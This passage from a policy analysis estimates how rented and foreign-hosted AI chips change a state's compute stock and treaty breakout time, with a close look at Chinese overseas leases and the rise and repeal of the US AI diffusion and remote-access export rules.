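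American developers also depend on chips they don't own. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get most of the compute they use from cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle. An analyst who counted only the chips developers own would conclude that two of the world's leading developers had little ability to train models.

This argument applies only to training. A customer that rents chips to run a finished model loses that service when the lease ends. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell line, which includes the B200, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that it wanted them for serving users. A small state that rented all its compute would also have trouble using its new model after a shutdown, since it would have few chips at home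 to run it on, whereas China has plenty.

### Renting before anyone calls it a breakout

A Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in Malaysia without the US government's knowledge until November 2026, when a US rule required overseas data centers to identify their Chinese end users, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reported. Before then, the government had little idea how much of this renting was going on. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, then accused the company of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. A Chinese official called such claims smears.

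A few days after the accusation, enforcement staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, began listing the countries where Chinese firms use Nvidia chips remotely, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Kratsios was right about Thailand, the agency started looking for rentals like this one after Kimi K3 was finished. The model is also open-weight, so anyone can download it and no government can take it back.

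Host governments can be slow to investigate too. In June 2025, about three months after the engineers landed, Malaysia's government was still checking press reports about their trip (Fortune, 2025).

Rented chips can also change purpose without any outward sign. Carnegie Endowment research on cloud access (2026) finds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. A company that reserved a cluster to improve its chatbot could start a banned run on it without buying, shipping or building anything.

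A state that expects to lose access can rent more in advance. Chinese companies were doing something similar in November 2026, for commercial reasons. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters story published by Hindustan Times, described a major Chinese cloud provider debating whether to lock in overseas chips before Washington tightened the rules.

### Leases on record

Some of the rented chips are in American clouds. The Reuters article *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) used public tender documents to show that state-linked Chinese entities were getting US chips and AI models through Amazon and its competitors. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked entities that have sought restricted technology through clouds in third countries.

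The Wall Street Journal traced a smaller deal from Nvidia to the final customer. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays the Journal's findings. PC Gamer, drawing on the same investigation, reports that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat bought them after it had secured INF Tech as a customer. Chinese demand therefore brought these chips to Indonesia, but a territorial count would treat them as Indonesian capacity.

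ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a much larger plan in Malaysia. In March 2026 the Journal reported that it was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 B200 chips there. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* adds that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth, so most of the cluster was still planned. Aolani would own and run it, and Nvidia told reporters that the arrangement was legal if the data center complied with export controls, as Tom's Hardware reported.

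Tencent, another Chinese technology company, has agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. It also has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. The table counts each leased chip as 2.5 H100s, the ratio for a B200. For the Oracle deal, this assumes that the chips are Blackwells.

| Customer and operator | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
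|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, from Indosat | 2,300 | 5,800 | 2,030 days |
| Tencent, from a Japanese provider | 15,000 | 37,500 | 312 days |
| ByteDance, from Aolani (planned) | 36,000 | 90,000 | 130 days |
| Tencent, from Oracle | 100,000 | 250,000 | 47 days |

Even the INF Tech lease would matter under a strict treaty. In about two days, its chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level that Scher and colleagues would ban.

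Alibaba's share is harder to measure. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba, like ByteDance, has trained its latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses a range for Alibaba's projects because, unlike INF Tech, Alibaba had no confirmed chip count.

### From 670,000 to 9 million

King (2026) gives the widest published range for Chinese rentals in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. She estimates that Chinese companies could be accessing between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The upper figure is about 13 times the lower one because she based them on different kinds of evidence.

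For the upper bound, King started with Epoch AI's figures for all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracted the chips that Chinese customers could not be renting.

| Chips remaining after each step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
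| Without compute that cloud companies set aside for US frontier labs | 11 million |
| After sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 million |

The "Other" group includes small AI-focused cloud companies and national projects that foreign governments support, so it is unclear how many of its chips are for rent. The 9 million is everything that anyone could rent commercially. China would reach that figure only if its companies had leased all of it, leaving none for customers elsewhere. Even as a ceiling it may be too high, because King's total may include chips that cloud companies need for their own products. According to Epoch AI, Google needs many chips for products such as its recommender systems.

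The lower bound adds up the rentals by Chinese companies that journalists and researchers have found. King thinks the true number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. But the sum leaves out undiscovered deals, and it may include capacity that operators have announced but not yet installed. The INF Tech lease, the ByteDance plan with Aolani and Tencent's Japanese deal together come to about 133,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of her figure, so the rest must come from other deals.

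Cloud companies could answer much of the question with their customer records, but King knows of none that share this data with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what percentage of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

ChinaTalk's own estimate is 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster or group of clusters, drew random values from those ranges many times, and took the middle result. The biggest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle provides for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also multiplied the total by a guessed factor to allow for undiscovered rentals, so the estimate is less certain than its narrower range makes it look.

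### China's own chips and the ranking of states

ChinaTalk also estimated the chips inside China. It counted about 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese buyers imported legally, 452,000 that smugglers brought in and 904,000 that Chinese companies produced. The total is 1.8 million inside China, or 2.8 million including rentals. ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and again got about 2.8 million, though with a good deal of guesswork.

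Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the home stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts the median at roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips at home.

How important rentals look also depends on the figure used for home stock. King writes that adding the million or so rented H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts would raise China's compute by at least 80 percent. With ChinaTalk's own home-stock figure of 1.8 million, the increase is 57 percent.

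With 1.8 million H100-equivalents, China would need less than a week for 10²⁷ operations, so rentals hardly matter for a run of that size. For a run ten times larger they do:

| Rented compute included | China's total | Time for 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | 64 days |
| King's lower bound | 2.5 million | 47 days |
| ChinaTalk's estimate | 2.8 million | 41 days |
| King's upper bound | 10.8 million | 11 days |

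The totals may understate what the rented chips contribute. Almost half the compute China has legally imported is in H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and which are better at running models than training them. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and it is unclear whether Huawei's chips perform as well as advertised. Many of the rented chips are Blackwells, and Nvidia or a commercial operator maintains them, so a rented H100-equivalent is probably more useful in a training run than one in China.

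China ranks second to the United States with or without the rentals that reporters have documented. It would pass the United States only if its rentals came near King's ceiling. Nobody claims that Chinese companies rent 9 million H100-equivalents, but if they did, China could use 10.8 million, and everyone else together would have about 10 million of the chips that American companies sold.

The choice of counting method changes estimates for smaller states much more. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani would add only 5 percent to China's domestic stock. A territorial count would add 90,000 H100-equivalents to Malaysia's total, more than Pilz and colleagues recorded for the whole European Union in March 2025, although their data captured only a fraction of the EU's actual total. Switching from counting territory to counting use would barely change China's estimated breakout time but could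 greatly lengthen Malaysia's.

### Company leases and government orders

ByteDance leases chips for its own research and products, and the Chinese government does not hold the accounts. Counting those chips as China's therefore assumes that Beijing could take them over. That is fairly plausible for China, because Beijing has much the same power over ByteDance at home as Washington has over Amazon. Baptista and colleagues showed that some state-linked entities also rent directly, so no takeover would be needed in those cases.

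A takeover would still require ByteDance to stop whatever else the chips were doing, and the chips' operator might notice. Governments with less power over their companies would find a takeover harder. A usage count that includes every lease gives the earliest date a state could finish, assuming that its companies obeyed at once, and the likely date is later.

### One pool or many sites

Adding up leases also assumes that the chips can work together. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use their rented pool for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. The main obstacle is the distance between the rented sites. Their distance from China should matter little, since the chips in a Malaysian cluster exchange data mainly with each other and engineers can bring the training data by plane.

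If all 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate worked on one run, they would perform 10²⁷ operations in 11 days. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would take 130 days by itself. Combining sites is possible, but a Chinese customer would have to link data centers that belong to rival operators in different countries. An analyst should start from the largest cluster that one customer can use and add others only where there is evidence of fast links between them.

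### What the operator knows

A serious objection to the idea of a quiet breakout is that an operator knows who pays for its chips and how many are in use, so a customer can hardly hide a run on 36,000 of them.

In practice the operator may not pass the information on. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities and report certain transactions involving large AI models (Simpson Thacher 2024). ChinaTalk was still calling for such a rule after its inquiries to the cloud companies had failed.

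Some operators may also side with the customer. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, grew out of an offshore entity that a Chinese gaming firm set up with financial backing from the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware. It acquired up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips and provided computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centers. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. Even if Megaspeed did nothing illegal, a rival could not rely on such a company to report a suspicious training run.

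An honest operator also helps only the governments it reports to. If ByteDance started a banned training run on Oracle's chips, Washington might learn of it within days. But if a Gulf company did the same, Beijing would have to rely on Washington to pass on the warning.

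## How the US AI diffusion rule assigned chips to countries and companies, and how it ended

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips could go to most countries. To apply the limits, the agency had to decide whose total each chip counted toward, including foreign-controlled chips.

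When an approved American or allied cloud company built a data center abroad, BIS counted the chips toward that company's worldwide stock and not toward the host country's total. Of the three counts described so far, a territorial count would instead assign these chips to the host state, a usage count would assign them to the customers' countries, and a strict count would assign them to nobody.

BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. The agency wanted to keep powerful chips away from China and decide where large data centers would be built, not to estimate breakout times. But BIS staff had to settle the same disputes about hosted and rented chips that an analyst faces, and their answers show how counting chips by operator changes an estimate.

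### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, sellers needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to China, to most of the Middle East, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. The rule extended the requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three groups, which determined how BIS would treat each application.

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the group could import chips for use there without an individual licence or numerical limit once they had signed a one-time certificate.

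The most restricted group was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would deny any application from them by default. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 25 embargoed destinations.

The middle group contained every other country, including India, Israel, the Gulf states, Poland and Portugal. BIS would normally approve licences for these countries up to a fixed amount and refuse them beyond it.

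BIS considered both a buyer's location and where the company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. Chips moved freely only when both the data center and its owner were in the top group of countries. A Chinese company's data center in France would have faced the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai. An Emirati company building in France could not have used the exemption for French buyers, which matters for ventures like the planned French-Emirati data center.

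### 50,000 chips per country, and the small orders outside the limit

BIS allocated each middle-group country a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents at 15,824 TPP per H100. A country whose government gave the US suitable assurances could receive up to twice as much. Once a country reached its allocation, BIS would deny further applications.

The allocation was a running total, so a country that used all of it in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. BIS planned an annual review of the amounts for later years, and it set up a public dashboard to show how much each country had used. The dashboard would have given outside analysts official figures for many countries where they now rely on press reports.

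The limit would still have understated a country's actual stock. BIS (2025) counted only chips that it licensed from the start of 2025, so chips already installed did not count toward the limit. A state with 15,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could have held 65,000 at its limit.

Small orders also would not have counted toward a country's allocation, because BIS counted only the chips it had licensed. A company in the top or middle group could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

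The exemption best suited universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and was probably meant for them, since 1,700 H100s would take about 19 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. But 30 separate buyers in one country could have imported 51,000 H100-equivalents in a single year, slightly more than the country's three-year allocation. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its orders through subsidiaries. A government that asked 30 unrelated firms to order chips would have been harder to stop, though BIS would have seen the orders because sellers had to submit a certificate for each buyer.

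### Chips that counted toward a company

Much larger numbers of chips could reach the middle group of countries through two kinds of validated end users, companies that BIS had approved in advance.

National operators could come from any country outside the embargoed group. Each needed separate approval for every country where it wanted to build, and BIS could ask that country's government for assurances first. In return the company received its own quota, which grew every quarter until 2027:

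| Latest date | Total TPP allowed per company, per country | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| End of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times the chip allocation of the country it was in. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* uses an imaginary company, ABC, to explain how chips were counted. Without approval, every chip ABC receives under a licence counts toward the host country's allocation. Once ABC is approved as a national operator, it gets its own quota and its new chips no longer count toward the country's.

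The chips in that example may be in the same building and have the same owner before and after the approval, with only ABC's legal status changed. This makes sense for export control, because ABC has accepted security rules and inspections that an ordinary buyer hasn't. But it is a serious problem for a breakout estimate, because ABC could be a state-backed company whose home government could order it to start a prohibited run just as easily after the approval as before.

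The second kind, universal operators, had to come from the top group. They needed to apply only once and could then build in any country that was not under embargo. These are the companies that run the data halls discussed earlier, such as the American one in Abu Dhabi. BIS gave them no fixed quota. Instead, it limited how they could spread the AI chips they owned:

- At least 75 percent of their computing power had to be in the top group.
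- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside it.
- American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

Because the limits were percentages, a company could build more in the Gulf only if it also built more at home or in allied countries. It needed three chips in the top group for each one outside it. An American company that owns 2 million H100-equivalents would have to keep at least 1 million in the United States and could put up to 500,000 in the middle group, with no more than 140,000 in any one country.

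The 7 percent limit would have constrained the largest projects. If approved American companies owned all of the roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents expected at Stargate UAE, they would need about 36 million between them worldwide, almost twice what the main American chip sellers sold from 2022 through 2025. The project might still have been possible, because those sellers' customers will own many more by 2029, when the site could be complete, and BIS had not yet set any country limits beyond 2027.

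The rule did not limit the total number of chips in a country. If four companies each owned 2 million H100-equivalents and each put its full 7 percent in the same country, that country would host 560,000 H100-equivalents on top of its allocation.

### A state at its limit that hosts an American campus

Suppose a middle-group state has used its whole allocation by the end of 2027, and the American company with 2 million H100-equivalents has built a campus there with the maximum allowed, 140,000. Suppose also that the state had no advanced chips before 2025 and that nobody has used the small-order exemption. The prohibited system needs 10²⁷ operations, and the chips run at the effective speed used in the earlier examples.

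| Count | H100-equivalents | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that BIS counts toward the country's allocation | 50,000 | 234 days |
| Every chip on its territory | 190,000 | 62 days |

The choice changes the host's estimate by almost a factor of four but hardly affects the estimate for the United States. The American company alone could finish the run in 5.8 days with all its chips and in 6.3 days without the ones on the campus.

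If BIS had also approved a local company as a national operator and the company had filled its quota, there would be 510,000 H100-equivalents in the country, enough to finish in 23 days. BIS would still have counted only 50,000 toward the allocation. An analyst who took the allocation as the state's total compute would underestimate it by a factor of ten, and most of the uncounted chips would belong to a local company that the state could probably commandeer.

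BIS could justify leaving out the American campus if the company would keep control of it in a crisis, and the rule set several conditions to make that more likely. Approved companies needed "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips" and mechanisms to detect tampering. Their data centers needed a guard patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time, and outside assessors had to certify each year that the centers met federal security standards. Companies also had to report where their chips were twice a year and let BIS inspect their records on site.

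These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they would not stop an army from seizing the chips. BIS left the choice of procedures to the companies, and the penalties it listed would mostly have affected future business. It could revoke a company's approval, refuse it more chips or fine it. If Washington or the host government ended an agreement between them, BIS could also withdraw a company's right to operate in that country. The rule included no way to switch off installed chips remotely. Its conditions would have warned Washington of trouble and slowed a seizure, which justifies some discount on the 140,000 hosted chips but not leaving them out.

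### Where rented chips went

The rule counted a rented chip according to its owner's status, so chips that a middle-group company rented abroad would not have used up its own country's allocation. BIS instead tried to control what customers did with rented chips.

The rule created a new licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. Approved companies could not train such a model for a customer from outside the top group without permission, and buyers in the top group made the same promise in their certificate. Renting chips to run finished models remained legal, as did further training of an existing model if it used no more than a quarter of the operations in the original training.

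A state that planned to rent a cluster, train a prohibited system and copy out the weights would therefore have needed American permission both to train the system and to take the weights out of the country. BIS also told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they intended to export the model. These rules relied on the cloud company knowing what its customer was doing, and a state ready to break a treaty would presumably lie about it. The training rules would have made a secret run riskier without reducing the number of chips available for one.

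The leases that journalists have traced since then show how the limits on chips would have worked in practice:

| Customer and operator | H100-equivalents | Treatment under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, from Indosat in Indonesia | 5,800 | Over the small-order limit, so the chips would use up about 12 percent of Indonesia's allocation |
| Tencent, from a Japanese provider | 37,500 | No numerical limit if the chips are in Japan |
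| ByteDance, from Aolani in Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | Almost twice Malaysia's allocation, unless Aolani became a national operator |
| Tencent, from Oracle in Southeast Asia | 250,000 | If all in one country, Oracle would need 3.6 million worldwide |

These customers are all Chinese, but the limits in the table depend on the host country or the operator. The rule would probably have blocked ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, at least at first, because Malaysia's allocation was too small. The Japanese deal would have met the rule's numerical limits, but the provider would have had to promise not to train the largest closed models for Tencent. If Aolani had applied to become a national operator, it would also have had to give BIS a list of its customers. By 2026, when Aolani's deal became public, nobody was applying any of these limits.

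### Reasons for and against the rule

BIS defended the rule mainly on security grounds. It argued that better models could help people without specialist training build chemical or biological weapons, strengthen cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. It expected the same models to bring large economic benefits when approved companies used them under secure conditions, so it treated a chip in an approved company's data center differently from the same chip in an ordinary buyer's. A three-year schedule was also meant to let companies plan.

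According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule also aimed to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The 75 percent requirement did this directly. Some AI companies supported the rule, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, regretted its repeal. A statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement* called the rule "an important step forward in how we think about global access to advanced technologies".

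Several American technology firms complained that the limits hurt their business without solving the security problem. AFP's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* (2025) reports that some countries in the middle group also objected, saying the rule shut them out of technology they needed to develop AI. The Trump administration agreed with both complaints, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and arguing that it would damage American innovation and diplomacy.

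The complaint that the rule was complex is plausible, since identical chips in neighboring buildings could count toward a country, a national operator, an American company's worldwide stock or nothing at all. But each distinction had a purpose, and a simpler rule would have served fewer of those purposes. Counting every chip toward the host country, for example, would have left American cloud companies competing with local firms for the same 50,000 chips. The middle group's objection was about fairness and didn't depend on how BIS counted chips. Poland would have objected to any system that gave France unlimited chips and Poland a quota.

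A more relevant criticism for estimating breakout is that BIS's count concerned the reliability of companies. It measured how many chips a country had received without special safeguards, not how many its government could access.

### From January 2025 to November 2026

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, and it took legal effect from 13 January. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security requirements for data centers.

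On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the agency, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule while its formal repeal was pending. The older controls on China and most of the Middle East stayed in force. In practice, sellers again needed no licence for Malaysia, Indonesia and many other countries in the middle group.

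The text of the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Parts of it had restated earlier guidance, and companies could not be sure which of those parts still applied. An analyst who looked up the allocations in the summer of 2026 would have found the limit of 790 million TPP still listed and could easily have mistaken it for current policy.

BIS finally repealed the diffusion rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which was published and took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS confirms there that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and with it the country allocations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also removed the control on model weights, the exemptions for top-group buyers and small orders, and the approval program for data center companies.

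Two parts of the diffusion rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is an exemption that lets private companies receive chips without a licence while they develop, make or store them for customers outside the embargoed countries. The other, which matters more for counting compute, concerns chips made abroad with American technology. US export law already covered these chips, and the diffusion rule extended that coverage to every destination. The new rule keeps this extension, so the US can still control a chip that a Taiwanese factory ships straight to the Gulf.

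The new rule also keeps part of the old approach to counting. Besides restricting chips for data centers that rent heavily to Chinese companies, it requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the seller files reports. An American-owned campus in Malaysia therefore still gets easier treatment than a Malaysian-owned one, but BIS no longer limits how many chips either can receive.

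### Putting an expiry date on a discount

In February 2025, an analyst had good reason to think that no middle-group state would receive many chips outside approved companies before 2028. The limit was formally in force, and lawyers expected its aims to last. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) said that the reasons behind the rule "will continue to motivate Trump Administration officials" and advised clients to start preparing.

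The diffusion rule's chip allocations were gone within four months of the rule's publication. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) found that the new administration still wanted to keep American AI technology from adversaries, and the November 2026 rule is another attempt to do so.

The diffusion rule did not last, and an estimate of the UAE's breakout time based on its allocation could quickly have become wrong. Under the 2025 pact, G42 would get 100,000 chips a year. At 2.5 H100s each, that is 250,000 H100-equivalents, five times what the rule allowed the whole country over three years. The estimated breakout time for the usual run was 234 days with the country's allocation. It would be 47 days with one year of G42's chips, if the company had no other compute and the UAE government could use all of it. The allocation was never an absolute limit even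 under the rule, because G42 could have asked BIS to approve it as a national operator.

Conditions on hosted chips can lapse in the same way. The state in the earlier example has 50,000 chips under its allocation and hosts an American campus with 140,000. An analyst might decide that the anti-seizure procedures and inspections make half of the campus unusable in a breakout, which leaves 120,000 H100-equivalents and a breakout time of 98 days. If a new administration dropped the conditions and the campus became fully available to the host, the breakout time would fall to 62 days, with no change in the number of chips or in what satellite photographs show.

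An estimate that relies on such conditions should therefore give both figures and a date after which the longer one no longer applies. For rules that one administration can drop on its own, the next presidential inauguration is a sensible latest date. The diffusion rule took legal effect only a week before an inauguration. Conditions written now should not count past 20 January 2029 unless the next president renews them. A treaty or an act of Congress would justify a later date because it is harder to abandon.

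If officials announce that they will stop enforcing a condition, any discount based on it should end on the date of the announcement. For the diffusion rule, that was 13 May 2025, 18 months before the formal repeal. The start of the discount needs checking too. In February 2025 no company yet had to follow the anti-seizure procedures, and none ever had to, so an analyst who discounted hosted chips based on the published text was relying on precautions that might not exist.

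When a discount expires, the analyst has to review the conditions, and the new ones may well be stricter. Malaysia went from a limit on paper, to no limit, to a licence requirement in less than two years, but the chips that arrived in between are still there. Tighter export rules mostly affect later shipments, so an 18-month gap can shorten a country's breakout time for as long as the chips keep working.

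## Whether a supplier government can and will cut off rented compute in time

Chips already in a country keep working when Washington tightens export rules, but an operator can lock out a renter on any day of the lease. How much this protects other countries depends on the revocation lag, the time from the start of a breakout until the state breaking out loses access to foreign-controlled compute. The renter in the earlier examples owns 10,000 H100-equivalents, rents another 240,000 and needs 47 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations. With a 60-day lag, it would finish the run almost two weeks before the lockout.

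For a supplier government to cut off rented compute, someone has to notice the run, the government has to decide to stop it and give the operator a legal order, and the operator has to close the account. Closing an account can take minutes, and an operator may do it without waiting for an order. Noticing the run and deciding to stop it can take months, so most of the uncertainty about how long a cutoff takes comes from those two steps.

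### What an operator can see

An operator knows who is paying and for how many chips, and it can measure how long the chips run, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. That is often enough to recognize a large training run, because training keeps thousands of chips close to full power for weeks while they exchange data at regular intervals, whereas chips that answer users' questions get busier and quieter over the day. The operator can also multiply the number of chips by their hours and speed to calculate an upper limit on the number of operations, which is the quantity a treaty would probably restrict.

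The operator can't easily tell what the customer is training. The code, training data and weights are normally in storage that the operator has promised not to open, and the customer may hold the encryption keys. Nvidia's recent data center chips can also protect data during computation. The operator sees even less when a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software. A permitted run and a banned run of the same size could therefore look identical to the operator.

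Microsoft ran into this limit in 2025, when it investigated how an Israeli military unit was using its cloud after journalists had reported on it. The company said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on business records, including how much storage the Israeli defense ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought. Those records confirmed parts of the journalists' reporting.

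Resale makes it even harder to see who is using the compute. The company that runs the machines may know only the reseller, whose customer may be training a model for somebody else. An operator that sees a legal company from a friendly country on the lease has little reason to investigate a busy cluster, because heavy use is normal.

Even an alert operator couldn't react in time to enforce a very low threshold. A renter with 250,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ operations, the level Scher and colleagues would ban, in a little over an hour. A supplier could enforce such a ban on rented chips only by restricting who can rent large clusters.

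### Selling computing time was not an export

For most of the cloud industry's history, BIS advised companies that selling computing time was not an export. The customer receives the results of a calculation but no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations. Cloud companies relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

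BIS could still attach conditions to the hardware. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) set terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, including a requirement that buyers screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. But the requirement bound only the companies that received chips on those terms.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle by statute whether BIS can regulate remote access. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list and let BIS require licences for it and penalize violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

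The Senate had not passed the House bill as of November 2026, NDTV Profit reported. It referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to Congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons are backing their own version. The House bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts or Congress includes its text in another law.

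Congress may restrict remote access to advanced chips through the annual defense bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. Neither house had yet passed the final package.

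The two bills would affect breakout estimates differently. The Remote Access Security Act would cover use by foreign persons generally, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), so BIS could probably use it against a renter from almost any country. The provisions Eastland describes target China.

### The November 2026 rule

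BIS acted before Congress did, with a remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the diffusion rule. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows that the site will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The agency said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on shipments by renting in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

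"Large" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 750 H100s by a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This threshold is less than half of what an ordinary company could have bought without a licence under the diffusion rule, and INF Tech's lease in Jakarta is nearly eight times larger. A cluster just under the threshold would take about 43 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but just over two weeks to perform 10²⁴.

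BIS counts the computing power that a data center provides to these customers, and it combines the totals for sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". If it counted each site separately, a Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of 50 connected buildings and train on all of them together. Under the rule, the company could still rent the same number at unconnected sites, but it would struggle to use them for a single run.

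The rule also covers changes of use after export. If a data center imported its chips legally for local customers and later leases them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that played no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn their buyers about it, according to National Law Review (2026).

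The rule also covers some customers who are not Chinese. It requires a licence when somebody uses the remote access to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Under US export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. If a data center can't or won't say enough about its customers, the supplier must presume that it needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt.

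Operators that were already providing this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, so it may approve some of the leases.

For the listed countries, the rule should shorten two of the steps. BIS will learn from licence applications which companies rent large clusters and where, information it had to piece together in the summer of 2026. It can also impose a licence requirement on specified chips by writing to an individual company, without drafting a new rule. It did this in August 2022, when it told Nvidia that sales of the A100 and H100 to China needed a licence, effective immediately.

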